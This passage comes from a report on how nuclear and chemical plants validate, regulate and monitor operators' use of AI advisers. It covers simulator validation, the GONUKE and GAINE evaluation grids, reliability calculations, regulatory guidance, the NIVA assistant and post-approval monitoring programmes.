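| Verification and validation | Verification and validation | Check the displays against the operators' tasks and human factors guidelines, then test complete crews in a simulator |
| Implementation and operation | Design implementation, monitoring of human performance | Confirm that the installed tool matches the one the crews tested, and keep checking performance afterwards |

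The simulator test in the third phase is the integrated system validation. The NRC expects this validation when a modification changes operators' tasks, makes them more demanding, or affects displays and procedures in ways that may degrade performance. A minor change may not need it. A tool that identifies the leaking generator changes how the crew reaches its diagnosis, so a plant would find it hard to justify calling the change minor, even if the tool cannot move a valve.

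### Crews and scenarios in an integrated system validation

The validation tests equipment, software, procedures and people together. Before it begins, the plant corrects any significant problems its experts found in the displays. The testers may work for the same company as the designers, but they must never have been on the design team.

The crews are people who will do the job, such as licensed operators, rather than trainers or engineers. They should vary in experience, age and qualifications as the plant's operators do. The NRC rules out members of the design organisation, people who took part in earlier evaluations and crews chosen because they perform well. Participants train much as plant staff would until their performance levels off, but they do not practise the test scenarios. The plant also has to test its minimum, normal and maximum staffing levels.

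The simulator has to match the control room closely, including its noise, lighting and data delays. If an AI tool responds in two seconds on the vendor's server but takes 20 in the plant, the test would need to use the 20-second delay.

A plant could make its results look better by choosing easy scenarios. The NRC therefore warns against relying too much on familiar textbook accidents, events that are simple to simulate, and cases where everyone expects success. The scenarios should include overload, sudden changes in workload, fatigue where possible, and situations designed to provoke errors. For the leak-finding tool, the tests could reuse events from the coordination test, such as an isolation that stops halfway, and add a wrong diagnosis caused by a faulty radiation monitor.

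Each crew gets a similar range of scenarios, in an order that varies between crews. The NRC advises against assigning scenarios at random, because chance evens out differences only when there are many crews. A pilot test, with people who will not take part in the main test, shows whether the scenarios and measurements work.

Language models complicate this design because the plant has to present a scenario the same way each time, but a model may word its answer differently for each crew or even give a different diagnosis. Assessors could replay recorded answers in the runs that decide whether the design passes, then use the live model in additional runs. The recorded answers would make the crews comparable, and the live runs would show what happens when an operator asks an unscripted question.

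### Pass criteria and failures

Before the test, the plant sets a criterion for each measure and states whether missing it means failure or only helps to diagnose problems. The measures cover the plant's condition, the crew's tasks, situation awareness, workload and physical matters such as whether operators can read the displays. The NRC recognises four bases for a criterion, shown here with invented examples:

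| Basis | Example for the leak-finding tool | Use |
|---|---|---|
| A requirement from engineering analysis | The crew isolates the leaking generator within the time the accident analysis allows | Pass or fail |
| A benchmark from one existing system | The crew is no slower than crews in the present control room | Pass or fail |
| A norm from many earlier systems | Workload stays within the range seen in comparable control rooms | Diagnosis |
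| Expert judgement | The crew compares the tool's answer with the radiation readings before acting | Diagnosis |

The last measure should have its own pass mark. A crew that follows correct advice without checking it will easily meet the time limit, but it would isolate the wrong generator just as quickly if the advice were wrong.

Few plants can test many crews, so even a perfect result leaves much uncertainty. If six crews face a scenario and all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. Showing that crews fail less than once in a hundred attempts would take about 300 successful runs by different crews. A validation can therefore expose a poor design but cannot prove that human error is very rare. The NRC asks plants to allow a margin when they interpret the results, since performance may vary more in service than in the test. Plants also have to state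 the test's limitations, such as the absence of pressure to keep producing electricity.

When performance misses a criterion, the plant records a "human engineering discrepancy". It must resolve any discrepancy on a pass-or-fail measure before it accepts the design, but it can leave less serious ones in place if it justifies doing so. Its analysts assess how each discrepancy affects safety, whether several small ones add up to a serious problem, and whether the same mistake may occur elsewhere in the control room. They normally test a correction with the method that revealed the problem.

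For example, two crews might isolate the wrong generator because the radiation readings are on a different screen from the tool's advice. After moving the readings, the plant would repeat the scenario, preferably with crews that have not seen it. A plant with only six crews could soon run out of crews that are new to the scenario, which is a strong reason to find such problems before the final test.

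### GONUKE, a grid of evaluation methods (research framework)

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory devised the Guideline for Operational Nuclear Usability and Knowledge Elicitation, or GONUKE, in 2015 to help designers choose tests throughout a project. Boring and colleagues match its four phases to those of NUREG-0711:

| Type of evaluation | Planning ("pre-formative") | Design ("formative") | Finished design ("summative") | Operation ("post-summative") |
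|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: experts compare the design with a standard | Review of requirements | Check against usability rules | System verification | Requalification against new standards |
| Validation: users show what they can do | Baseline test | Usability test | Integrated system validation | Training results and operating trends |
| "Epistemiation": designers collect users' knowledge | Walkthrough of the task | Operators' comments on the design | Operators' comments on performance | Reviews of operators' experience |

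The last type matters most when a plant replaces old controls, because operators know things about running the process that no document records. An operator might explain that one level gauge always lags behind the others after a pump starts. Without that information, the developers of a diagnostic tool might treat the lag as a fault.

The NRC's model in NUREG-0711 covers tests during display design and two kinds of verification, as well as the final validation. Boring and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they argue that it equates evaluation almost entirely with the final validation. But the grid makes it easier to see which early tests a project has left out. It also supports a graded approach, in which the effort depends on the risk and designers skip evaluations they do not need.

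### GAINE, a grid for language models (research proposal)

GAINE, which Boring and colleagues proposed in 2026, follows a language model from its data to its use. It keeps verification and validation but replaces the collection of users' knowledge with benchmarking, meaning comparison with other models or earlier versions. The numbers below identify its 12 boxes:

| Type of evaluation | Data | Development | Deployment | Monitoring |
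|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | 1. Are the data correct? | 2. Are the model and its training correct? | 3. Does the system work within its limits? | 4. Does it still do so? |
| Validation | 5. Do the data represent real use? | 6. Does the model do the task correctly? | 7. Does the system work for users' actual tasks? | 8. Does it still work for them? |
| Benchmarking | 9. How do the data compare with others? | 10. How does the model compare with others? | 11. How does the system compare with earlier releases? | 12. Has performance drifted? |

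Each box contains a system check (a), which software can run automatically, and a human check (b), in which experts or users judge the result, making 24 checks in all. Sometimes a human check has to come first. For example, Idaho National Laboratory is digitising records from 52 historic research reactors, many of which predate any standard way of classifying such information. Experts have to sort the records (1b) before software can test their quality (5a).

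The laboratory has also used six of the checks on MIRACLE, a small language model that searches the NRC's public documents. Software and experts checked the data (1a and 1b), then tested whether versions of the model could answer general and nuclear questions (6a and 6b). Finally, the researchers compared versions in use (11a and 11b). Boring and colleagues report that a system can score well on automated measures and still have shortcomings when people use it, so one kind of check cannot replace the other.

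### Applying GAINE to a procedure search

A hypothetical assistant illustrates how a plant might choose among the 24 checks. An operator describes a problem, such as feedwater flow falling on one steam generator, and the assistant finds the matching procedure and links to the approved page. The plant bought the language model and does no further training on it. The assistant recommends no actions, but it could still cause harm by returning an outdated procedure or one for a different fault with similar symptoms.

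The plant would need these checks before release:

| Box | Check |
|---|---|
| 1a and 5a | Software compares the stored procedures with the plant's list of current revisions and finds missing or unreadable pages |
| 1b | Procedure writers trace a sample of passages back to the approved documents |
| 5b | Operators supply questions in the words they would use during a disturbance |
| 3a | Software confirms that every answer shows its source and revision, and that the assistant admits when it finds no procedure |
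| 3b | Experts review whether it is ready for use, including what the crew does if it stops working |
| 7a | Software puts several hundred questions with known answers to the finished system |
| 7b | Crews use it in simulator scenarios, including some in which it returns the wrong procedure |
| 11b | Crews find the same procedures with the assistant and with the existing index |

The plant would also prepare two checks for use after release. It would repeat the conformance tests whenever a procedure changes (4a) and monitor the system automatically (8a). It could decide on the other four monitoring checks (4b, 8b, 12a and 12b) once it knew how often operators used the assistant.

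A graded approach could skip the four checks on building and tuning the model (2a, 2b, 6a and 6b), because the tests of the finished system would reveal the errors that matter here. The plant has no second set of procedures to compare (9a and 9b). Choosing between models (10a and 10b) is mainly a purchasing decision, and the trial with crews makes an automated comparison (11a) less important.

These omissions would no longer be reasonable if the assistant changed. The plant would need to compare a new version of the model with the old one, and to run the skipped development checks if the model were trained further on plant documents. If the assistant began to recommend actions, the plant should treat it as an adviser and consider the full grid.

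Boring and colleagues distinguish human-in-the-loop evaluation, in which people check a model, from human-centred evaluation, which checks that people can use it. GAINE mainly addresses the first. If a procedure writer reads 50 answers at a desk and finds two errors, that measures the assistant's accuracy, but it doesn't show whether an operator would notice the same errors while alarms are sounding.

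Box 7b comes closest to closing the gap because users try the system in their actual work. But GAINE lists only types of methods and sets no pass marks, so a plant could satisfy Box 7b with a short acceptance trial in which every answer is right. If 300 automated questions produce no errors, the plant can be 95% confident that the error rate on similar questions is below 1%. It would still need the simulator to see how crews respond to any remaining errors.

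### Can existing safety analysis handle a human-AI team?

Nuclear plants estimate their risk with probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts ask what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. They then combine the probabilities of equipment failures and human errors along each path to an accident. Human reliability analysis supplies the probabilities of human error.

Bye thinks engineers should first define operational boundaries according to the risk, then set requirements for any technology used within them. He spoke at the NRC's March 2026 conference session *Me, Myself, and AI*, but disagrees with its announcement, which presupposed that AI and autonomous technologies "redefine operational boundaries".

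Bye expects existing human reliability methods to remain usable because most modern ones start with the person's role. An analyst asks what the operator has to notice, decide and do, and the answer may be the same whether advice comes from fixed rules or a neural network. Digital controls and automation have created failure modes that analysts must include, but Bye doubts that AI adds more.

Bye's view that safety requirements should not depend on the technology extends to validating a system with its users. A good reason to agree is that under a lower standard for AI, a plant could increase the danger to its neighbours simply by changing its software, while under a higher one, a regulator might reject a tool that was safer than the equipment it would replace.

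The harder problem is finding the right numbers for the analysis. Let q be the probability that an adviser is wrong in a particular accident, F the probability that the crew accepts the wrong advice, and m the probability that the crew fails despite right advice. If a crew that rejects wrong advice always recovers, then

P(failure) = qF + (1 − q)m

With q = 0.05, F = 0.5 and m = 0.02, the crew fails in 4.4% of cases, which is lower than the 10% that HSE says analysts typically assume for an operator responding to an alarm. But an analyst who treated the adviser and the crew as independent safeguards would multiply 0.05 by 0.10 and get 0.5%, almost nine times too low. They are not independent, because the adviser's mistake makes the crew's mistake more likely.

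The result also depends on the accident. If the adviser's training data contained nothing like it, q might be 0.9, and the crew would fail in about 45% of cases. With these values of F and m, the adviser reduces risk only if it is wrong in fewer than one in six such accidents. Its average accuracy over thousands of ordinary faults would not show that it meets this limit.

This supports Bye's view that the established methods can describe a human-AI team, provided that analysts include the dependence. It also suggests an answer to his question of whether to analyse the AI separately or together with its users. Engineers can estimate q by testing the model alone, but F depends on the crew, display and tool together, so it has to be estimated from simulator trials in which the tool gives wrong advice. F may also rise over time. Bye asks whether people who have only monitored a plant for a long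 period will still be able to intervene.

### What nuclear authorities advise (guidance)

In 2024, the British, US and Canadian nuclear regulators published a joint paper on AI that sets out principles but creates no new legal duties. Kraev (2024), in *Nuclear Regulators Call For ‘Right Balance Of Trust’ With Human Operators*, reports that the regulators consider this balance essential to using AI successfully. They thought the nuclear industry was unlikely to agree on AI-specific standards soon, and recommended adapting existing nuclear standards in the meantime. That gives a plant a reason to start with NUREG-0711, even though it predates modern language models.

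*Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in September 2025, advises developers to decide from the start how much people will oversee a system. People may take part in each decision, supervise decisions that the AI makes, or have little or no involvement. The publication is non-binding and does not represent a consensus of the IAEA's member states.

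Where a person is integral to the system, the IAEA recommends evaluating that person's performance as part of the AI's. An operator who accepts every recommendation will not catch the AI's errors. Operators therefore need to know what to monitor, when to step in and what to do next, with enough training to judge both the plant and the AI. The agency suggests that regulators may develop ways to assess this competence, such as certification and continuing tests, but it does not specify a test.

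The IAEA also describes a gradual route to autonomy. The AI first makes recommendations while operators run the plant as usual, then gets more responsibility under supervision, and may eventually work alone. Developers should document this plan and set measures for moving from one stage to the next.

Measures of an AI tool's performance need to count its errors before people correct them. If an AI adviser makes 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and operators catch 18 of the errors, two reach the plant. The team's error rate is 0.2%, but the AI's is 2%, so removing the operators would let ten times as many errors through. Early trials also carry a risk. The NRC warns that staff may use a new display by mistake if it is placed beside the old one before it is functional, and asks plants to mark its status clearly.

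The IAEA is less consistent about direct control. It advises plants to isolate AI from safety-critical systems such as reactor control, but also discusses strict limits for an AI system that controls a reactor. A developer would have to settle with the national regulator which position applies. The agency recommends contacting regulators early, even when a tool does not affect the plant's licence, and suggests describing the training of the tool's users, among other things.

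Some regulators are preparing for AI through trials and reviews. The IAEA describes an exercise in which Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation and Environment Agency worked through mock safety cases for two AI applications. The resulting recommendations included introducing AI in phases and understanding human factors throughout the system's life. Håkansson and Blackett (2025), in *Application of artificial intelligence technologies and machine learning for nuclear power plants*, call for standardised guidelines and safety requirements. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority, which commissioned the review, plans to follow developments but sees no need for specific further action in the short term.

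### The NRC's Part 53 (binding law)

In 2026, the NRC completed Part 53, a set of regulations for licensing new commercial reactors of any technology. Morrow and Hughes Green quote its requirement that a design reflect "state-of-the-art human factors principles". This requirement applies wherever people are expected to perform or support work that keeps safety or emergency functions available, so it could cover an AI tool in a remote operations centre or a maintenance workshop as well as in the control room.

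How much an applicant has to show depends partly on what the plant needs its operators to do. Part 53 distinguishes plants that can bring an accident under control without operator action from those that need it. Separate NRC guidance lets reviewers adjust the depth of their human factors review to a design's safety significance, novelty and demands on people. Reviewers would probably examine a diagnostic tool more closely at a plant where the crew has to choose the right response.

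A lighter review makes sense if passive equipment can control an accident without operator action. But Morrow and Hughes Green note that high autonomy causes particular difficulties when operators may still have to intervene in unexpected conditions. An applicant who claims operators need not act should therefore show what happens if operators act on bad advice from the tool, for example by switching off cooling that would have worked without them.

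### The EU AI Act (binding law)

The EU AI Act applies across industries and sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. As published in 2024, it requires the provider of such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. The organisation using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

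A plant's AI can count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act in two ways. The first is by falling under Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes the relevant entry as safety components in critical infrastructure whose failure could endanger people's lives and health. The 2024 text limits this entry to digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The second is by being a regulated product, or a safety component of one, when product safety law requires an outside assessment.

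An AI system with a safety role at a nuclear power station would probably fall under the first route, because the station supplies electricity. A procedure search tool with no safety function probably would not, although that could change if a wrong result endangered people. A plant that makes formaldehyde supplies none of the listed services, so its AI would more likely become high-risk as part of regulated equipment. Two plants could therefore use the same adviser and have different duties under the Act.

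A 2026 amendment postponed these high-risk duties, and none of them applies yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for Annex III uses will apply from 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the Annex III delay is 16 months and that the duty of human oversight is unchanged.

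One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Companies that follow the EU's harmonised standards are presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. According to the European Parliament, the standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI by October 2026, the one on quality management. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the amendment's changes are more cosmetic than real and mainly gave the EU more time.

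The duties describe abilities but don't set a pass mark. A stop button and a training certificate, which a company might present as evidence of oversight, don't show that an operator will recognise when to stop the system. Simulator runs in which the AI tool gives wrong advice would be much better evidence, and a plant could collect it before the standards are complete.

### Chemical plants and refineries

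Chemical plants and refineries must also follow general process safety rules, which apply to changes whether or not they involve AI. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's process safety management standard legally binds sites with large enough quantities of highly hazardous chemicals. Employers must have written procedures for managing changes to technology, equipment and operating procedures, and must train the affected operators before the changed process starts.

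Employers must also record how they verified that each operator understood the training, but they can choose the method. A written quiz could show whether operators remember an alarm adviser's limitations, and a simulator exercise could show whether they reject its advice when a flow meter reading contradicts it.

In Britain, HSE guidance on alarms gives a plant reason to reassess the whole alarm function when it adds an AI adviser to a critical alarm. A plant that claims operators using the adviser fail less than one time in ten needs response times and error rates from trials in which the adviser is sometimes wrong.

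## How is readiness kept up once the tool is in use?

A simulator trial gives evidence about one version of an AI tool, in one plant, with the operators who work there at the time. Vendors update their tools, plants change and people leave, so the evidence goes out of date.

### Why an approval expires

An updated model can improve overall and still get worse on some cases, like the retrained adviser that began to miss pump faults. If an alarm adviser diagnoses 470 of 500 stored cases correctly and its next version diagnoses 480, the new version may have fixed 25 errors and introduced 15 new ones.

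The process also drifts away from the data used to build the model. In Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control*, Brian Ashcraft, an engineering specialist at the chemical company Dow, says a unit that has run well for months may start to underperform for ordinary reasons: a heat exchanger restricts production, an instrument begins to plug, or the feed changes. Slow change of this kind can be dangerous. The American Bureau of Shipping partly blames small alterations over the years for the crisis on the cruise ship *Viking Sky*.

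Staff turnover removes people who know the process and the tool's weak points. Chemical Processing cites a Deloitte forecast that roughly 20% of the chemical industry's current workforce will retire by 2030. At that rate, a plant with 30 operators would lose about six to retirement, plus any who change jobs.

The evidence on how trust changes over time is weaker. The trivia experiment by Martell and colleagues covered only 20 answers, so it cannot show whether months of correct advice would lead operators to stop checking it.

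The closest evidence on fading skill comes from an older form of automation in the process industry, advanced process control (APC). This software adjusts several controllers together to keep a unit near its most profitable limits. Dave Strobhar, a human factors engineer who works with plant operators, told Chemical Processing that operators' skills declined as APC took over. One operator told him that APC "makes good operators better and bad operators worse".

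Strobhar watched two operators deal with equipment failures on the same type of unit. When a belt broke on a cooling fan, one operator foresaw that the APC would cut the feed in response to the rising temperature. He adjusted the model to hold the feed steady during the repair, and the unit was back to normal within 20 minutes. The other operator could not explain why the feed to her unit had been cut, except to say that the APC had done it.

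These are anecdotes, and they don't show whether the second operator had lost a skill or never had it. Practice can restore a lost skill, but an operator who never had it needs to be taught. A plant can tell which is the case only if it measures operators' unaided performance before installing the tool.

### NIVA in US nuclear plants

In August 2026, the company Atomic Canyon made NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, available across the US nuclear fleet. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes its two parts. The Knowledge Assistant uses regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports to answer plain-language questions. The Operating Experience Assistant searches records of past events by meaning and keyword, and lets users ask follow-up questions about the results.

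Three industry bodies helped develop and validate NIVA: the Nuclear Energy Institute, EPRI (the Electric Power Research Institute) and INPO (the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations). They chose Atomic Canyon through a competition, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). According to Austin's March 2026 talk at an NRC symposium, *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*, INPO sponsored the project, EPRI managed it, and the oversight committee included all three bodies and five power companies. The pilot lasted six months. Its early adopters included Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors at 12 plants.

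The industry has adopted AI quickly. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an October report by *IEEE Spectrum* magazine, which found that nearly all 94 US reactors had the chance to adopt AI this year and that most did. That figure covers more than NIVA. The report also discusses Nuclearn, a competitor that counts more than 65 US partners, including NuScale, a developer of small reactors. Not all of these partners are reactors, and neither figure shows how many people use the tools or how often.

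The adoption figures do not show readiness, because a plant can accept a tool just to save time on paperwork. Evidence of readiness would include the share of NIVA's wrong answers that users notice, but Austin's slides and the launch coverage do not report it. They also omit the error rate and the number of pilot users. The slides label every screenshot as unverified output and state that the pilot would determine the cost of a full production version.

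The trade journal Nuclear Engineering International (NEI Magazine) claims, without giving figures, that earlier work at the Diablo Canyon plant proved the technology free of dangerous errors. A public benchmark that Atomic Canyon is preparing with Idaho National Laboratory could provide some figures. The American Nuclear Society's *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks* reports that the company plans to release the data, criteria and software openly. Plants would still have to test their staff, because the benchmark would test only the language models.

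NIVA's answers cite the original records, so users can check them. A plant could log how often users open the cited records, and occasionally test users with an answer whose citation does not support it. These measures might be enough for a search tool used away from the controls. *IEEE Spectrum* notes that NIVA and Nuclearn's language models "don't go anywhere near power plant operations".

Atomic Canyon's next module is a troubleshooting assistant that would suggest possible equipment faults and guide staff through the investigation step by step. Austin's schedule placed the module in the second quarter of 2026, but in August the pilot had not yet begun. ScottMadden, a consultancy, argues that validation and training should increase as AI moves closer to engineering judgement. By that standard, a plant that has approved NIVA for finding documents should not extend the approval to diagnosis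 just because both functions share a login page.

Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, does not expect AI to make operating decisions even in the long term, according to 凤凰网's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *IEEE Spectrum* report. A person could still make a decision based on a wrong diagnosis.

### Chemical plant advisers that people switch off

Chemical plants have used software that recommends or makes changes to a running process for longer. AspenTech, which sells APC software, introduced an adviser called AVA in 2022. In one demonstration, a user asks why a crude oil unit is running below its target of 25,000 barrels a day. AVA takes a snapshot of the controller, simulates changes to each variable, and ranks the results by how close they come to the target. The company's chief AI technologist, Heiko Claussen, says that a language model asked to explain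 the controller would make something up.

Dow tried AVA on a couple of applications, with mixed results. Its experts felt they learned little more from AVA than from their existing displays. Dow has not given AVA to operators or less experienced support staff because the cost is high for the value it delivers.

Ashcraft also says that when people cannot explain what an adviser tells them, "the operator is obligated to turn it off", because the operator's job is to keep the plant safe and running. He says everybody with experience has been through this. His account is best read as describing a professional norm that operators bring to any new adviser. It can't describe how Dow's operators use AVA, because they have never had it, and he gives no count of how often tools are abandoned or how often the rejected advice was right.

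The norm makes sense for a tool that only optimises. If an operator refuses an unexplained change to the feed rate, the ordinary controllers carry on and the plant loses some production. But when a tool warns of a hazard, ignoring a correct warning can be as dangerous as following a wrong one. An operator who cannot explain the warning should check it against the instruments or move the process to a safer state while somebody investigates.

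Refusal becomes disuse when the operator had the means and time to check good advice but did not try, or when one bad experience leads them to reject everything the tool does. An operator who rejects a diagnosis because the temperature sensor behind it has drifted is exercising judgement. But if the tool is still switched off six months after a technician replaced the sensor, the plant is also losing its correct warnings.

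Ashcraft thinks that veterans often reach the same conclusion as AVA faster on their own, in which case they lose nothing by leaving it off. Newer operators stand to gain most from its ranked options, but he worries that they will carry out a recommendation without knowing why the problem arose. Newer operators are therefore the least able to judge the advice, and a plant that relies on veterans to catch AVA's errors will lose that protection as the veterans retire.

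Better explanations would help both groups. Control Global's *Preparing for AI is a matter of trust* reports on a 2025 panel where speakers from oil companies and Honeywell agreed that AI used for control must be explainable. Chevron's Allison Paquette recommended involving everyone from executives to maintenance technicians from the start. The speakers sell or introduce such tools, and they presented no before-and-after measurements of trust.

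Financial results are equally weak evidence of readiness. The chemical company Albemarle reports more than $150 million in annual savings from AI and analytics, which is good evidence that the models are useful but does not show what its operators would do if a model were wrong.

### Predicting failures from plant logs

Plants already record alarms and operators' actions but rarely analyse them. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu and colleagues tested whether such data could predict if an operator would respond correctly to an alarm. They wanted an alternative to eye trackers and EEG caps, which operators may find intrusive in daily work.

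The data came from the simulated formaldehyde plant, where each participant handled three faults. The researchers analysed 261 runs from 87 of the 92 participants. A run failed if the tank pressure did not recover, the plant shut down or, in the reactor fault, the reactor reached its highest temperature alarm.

They built two models. Logistic regression multiplies each measure x by a weight b and turns the sum into a probability:

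P(failure) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

A step-wise procedure adds measures one at a time and keeps those that improve the prediction. The other model, a Bayesian network, links each measure to the outcome and allows some links between measures. The researchers tested the network on 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Result | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Runs classified correctly | 89.5% | 86% |
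| Failures caught | 77.8% | 71% |
| Predicted failures that were real | 83.8% | 76.9% |

The number of alarms and the type of fault were the strongest predictors in both models. The number of displays opened and the response time were weaker predictors. In the regression, people who opened more displays failed less often, so a plant should not treat this as a sign of confusion. The time to the first action had no predictive value, although a faster first action was the clearest benefit of the AI adviser in the same experiments.

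As a baseline for the accuracy figures, a model that always predicted success would be right about 72% of the time, because that share of runs succeeded. Based on the success rates in the network, a simple rule that predicts failure in the reactor fault and success in the other two would be right in about 82% of runs and catch about 78% of failures, as many as the network did. The network's advantage is that only 16% of its predicted failures were false, compared with roughly 35% of the rule's.

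A control room could not use either model as it stands. The researchers supplied the models with the type of fault under way, out of three, but a real crew may still be trying to identify it. The alarm count covers the whole run and partly reflects the operator's own mistakes, since a failed response sets off more alarms. To give an early warning, a model would have to work from the first minute or two. Amazu and colleagues acknowledge that their models are static and plan to develop dynamic ones.

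Response time is also hard to interpret. A short time is good in the tank and supply faults, where it measures how long the participant took to make the right adjustment, but a long time is good in the reactor fault, where it measures how long the participant kept the temperature under control. The regression gives both the same weight.

The models differ on which support worked best in the reactor fault. The network estimates a 31% chance of success with the AI adviser and 52% with prioritised alarms and paper procedures, while the regression estimates 45% and 38%. The regression numbers the four set-ups 1 to 4 and applies a single weight to that number, so its estimates can only rise or fall steadily from one set-up to the next. The network's figures are probably closer to what happened, but with about 20 people in each group, neither ranking is secure.

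### Privacy and consent

The participants read an information sheet and signed a consent form, and two ethics committees approved the study. An employee is less free to refuse than they were. Log analysis is also less of a nuisance than a wearable sensor such as a headset or wristband, but it is easier to do without the operator knowing.

The risk of treating operators unfairly is considerable because failures are much rarer in a plant than in the experiment. Suppose 1% of alarm responses fail and the network performs as well as it did in the simulator, where it wrongly flagged about 6% of successes. In 1,000 responses, it would flag about eight of the ten failures and 58 of the 990 successes. Nearly nine in ten flags would be false, so a manager who used them for discipline would mostly punish operators who had responded successfully.

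Surveillance could also distort the data, because operators who expect trouble for overriding the tool will accept more of its advice, including the wrong advice. A plant could reduce this risk through a written agreement with its staff that covers what it records, who sees names and how long it keeps the records, and that bars it from using the scores for discipline. It could also report results by crew or by type of fault, and let operators see and correct their own records. In the EU, the law may require more than an agreement, because the AI Act lists AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance among its high-risk uses.

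### A programme for the years after approval

Much of what a plant needs to keep up readiness already exists in some form. The NRC's review model, HRL 9 and the last phase of GAINE all include monitoring of human performance after installation. Applying these routines to a tool that can give wrong advice is new.

| Part of the programme | Established practice | Proposal for AI tools |
|---|---|---|
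| Records | Control systems log alarms and operators' actions | Log each recommendation, the model version, the operator's response and a later verdict on who was right |
| Simulator training | Licensed US nuclear operators requalify in cycles of at most two years | Include deliberately wrong advice in some sessions |
| Manual skill | Operators rehearse emergencies and equipment failures | Repeat familiar faults with the tool switched off, and time the response |
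| Reassessment | US process safety rules require sites they cover to manage technical changes and retrain affected operators | Reassess after model updates and after changes in how operators use the tool |

Judging later whether each override was right is the most laborious part of keeping the log, and the most important. Without that judgment, the log might show that operators overrode the adviser 40 times but not whether they were right. Engineers should also review a sample of the advice operators accepted, because a wrong recommendation may do no visible harm the first time it is followed.

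Even a complete log will contain few errors if the tool is good. Suppose an adviser makes 400 recommendations in six months and eight are wrong, of which operators accept two. The observed acceptance rate for wrong advice is 25%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 65% (at 95% confidence). Simulator sessions can provide more cases, since instructors can present as many wrong diagnoses as they need. A good session mixes errors the tool has made in service with correct advice that looks surprising. Instructors should tell operators afterwards which advice was wrong and which reading would have exposed it.

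AI may make such sessions easier to prepare. Halldale Group's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* (2026) reports that Nuclearn and the simulator company GSE Solutions have announced tools that would let instructors write scenarios in plain language, and would automatically summarise each trainee's performance and adapt quizzes to it. The companies have published no results. Nuclearn also plans to use simulator data for operator decision support, an area it has so far avoided. If one vendor's AI advises the crew, writes the test scenarios and marks the answers, it could miss the same problems in all three roles. An instructor should therefore choose the errors and check the marks.

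Crews' performance in practice without the tool should be compared with a baseline measured before installation. In the tank example from the start, operators have ten minutes between the alarm and the danger limit. If a crew took four minutes to diagnose the jammed valve before the adviser was installed, and takes seven without it a year later, the time left to act has fallen from six minutes to three. The plant would then have a reason to schedule more practice, even though the crew's performance with the adviser looks as good as ever.

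The plant should set its triggers for reassessment in advance, so that nobody has to argue for a review while production is waiting:

| Trigger | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new model version | All stored cases, then simulator scenarios for the faults on which its answers have changed |
| A new raw material, sensor or procedure | Tests of the cases it affects, and training for the operators |
| A new use, such as diagnosis in place of document search | The full assessment |
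| New operators | Individual sessions with right and wrong advice before they use the tool on shift |
| A sharp rise or fall in overrides | A review of who was right, then training or a correction to the tool |
| Slower diagnosis without the tool | More manual practice, then a new timed test |

Each plant would have to use its own judgement to set the limits for the last two, based on the time its process allows. The plant also needs a contract that obliges the vendor to announce updates and lets the plant keep the old version until the tests are complete. If the old version is unsafe, the plant has to switch the adviser off in the meantime, which is safe only if its crews have kept practising without the adviser.
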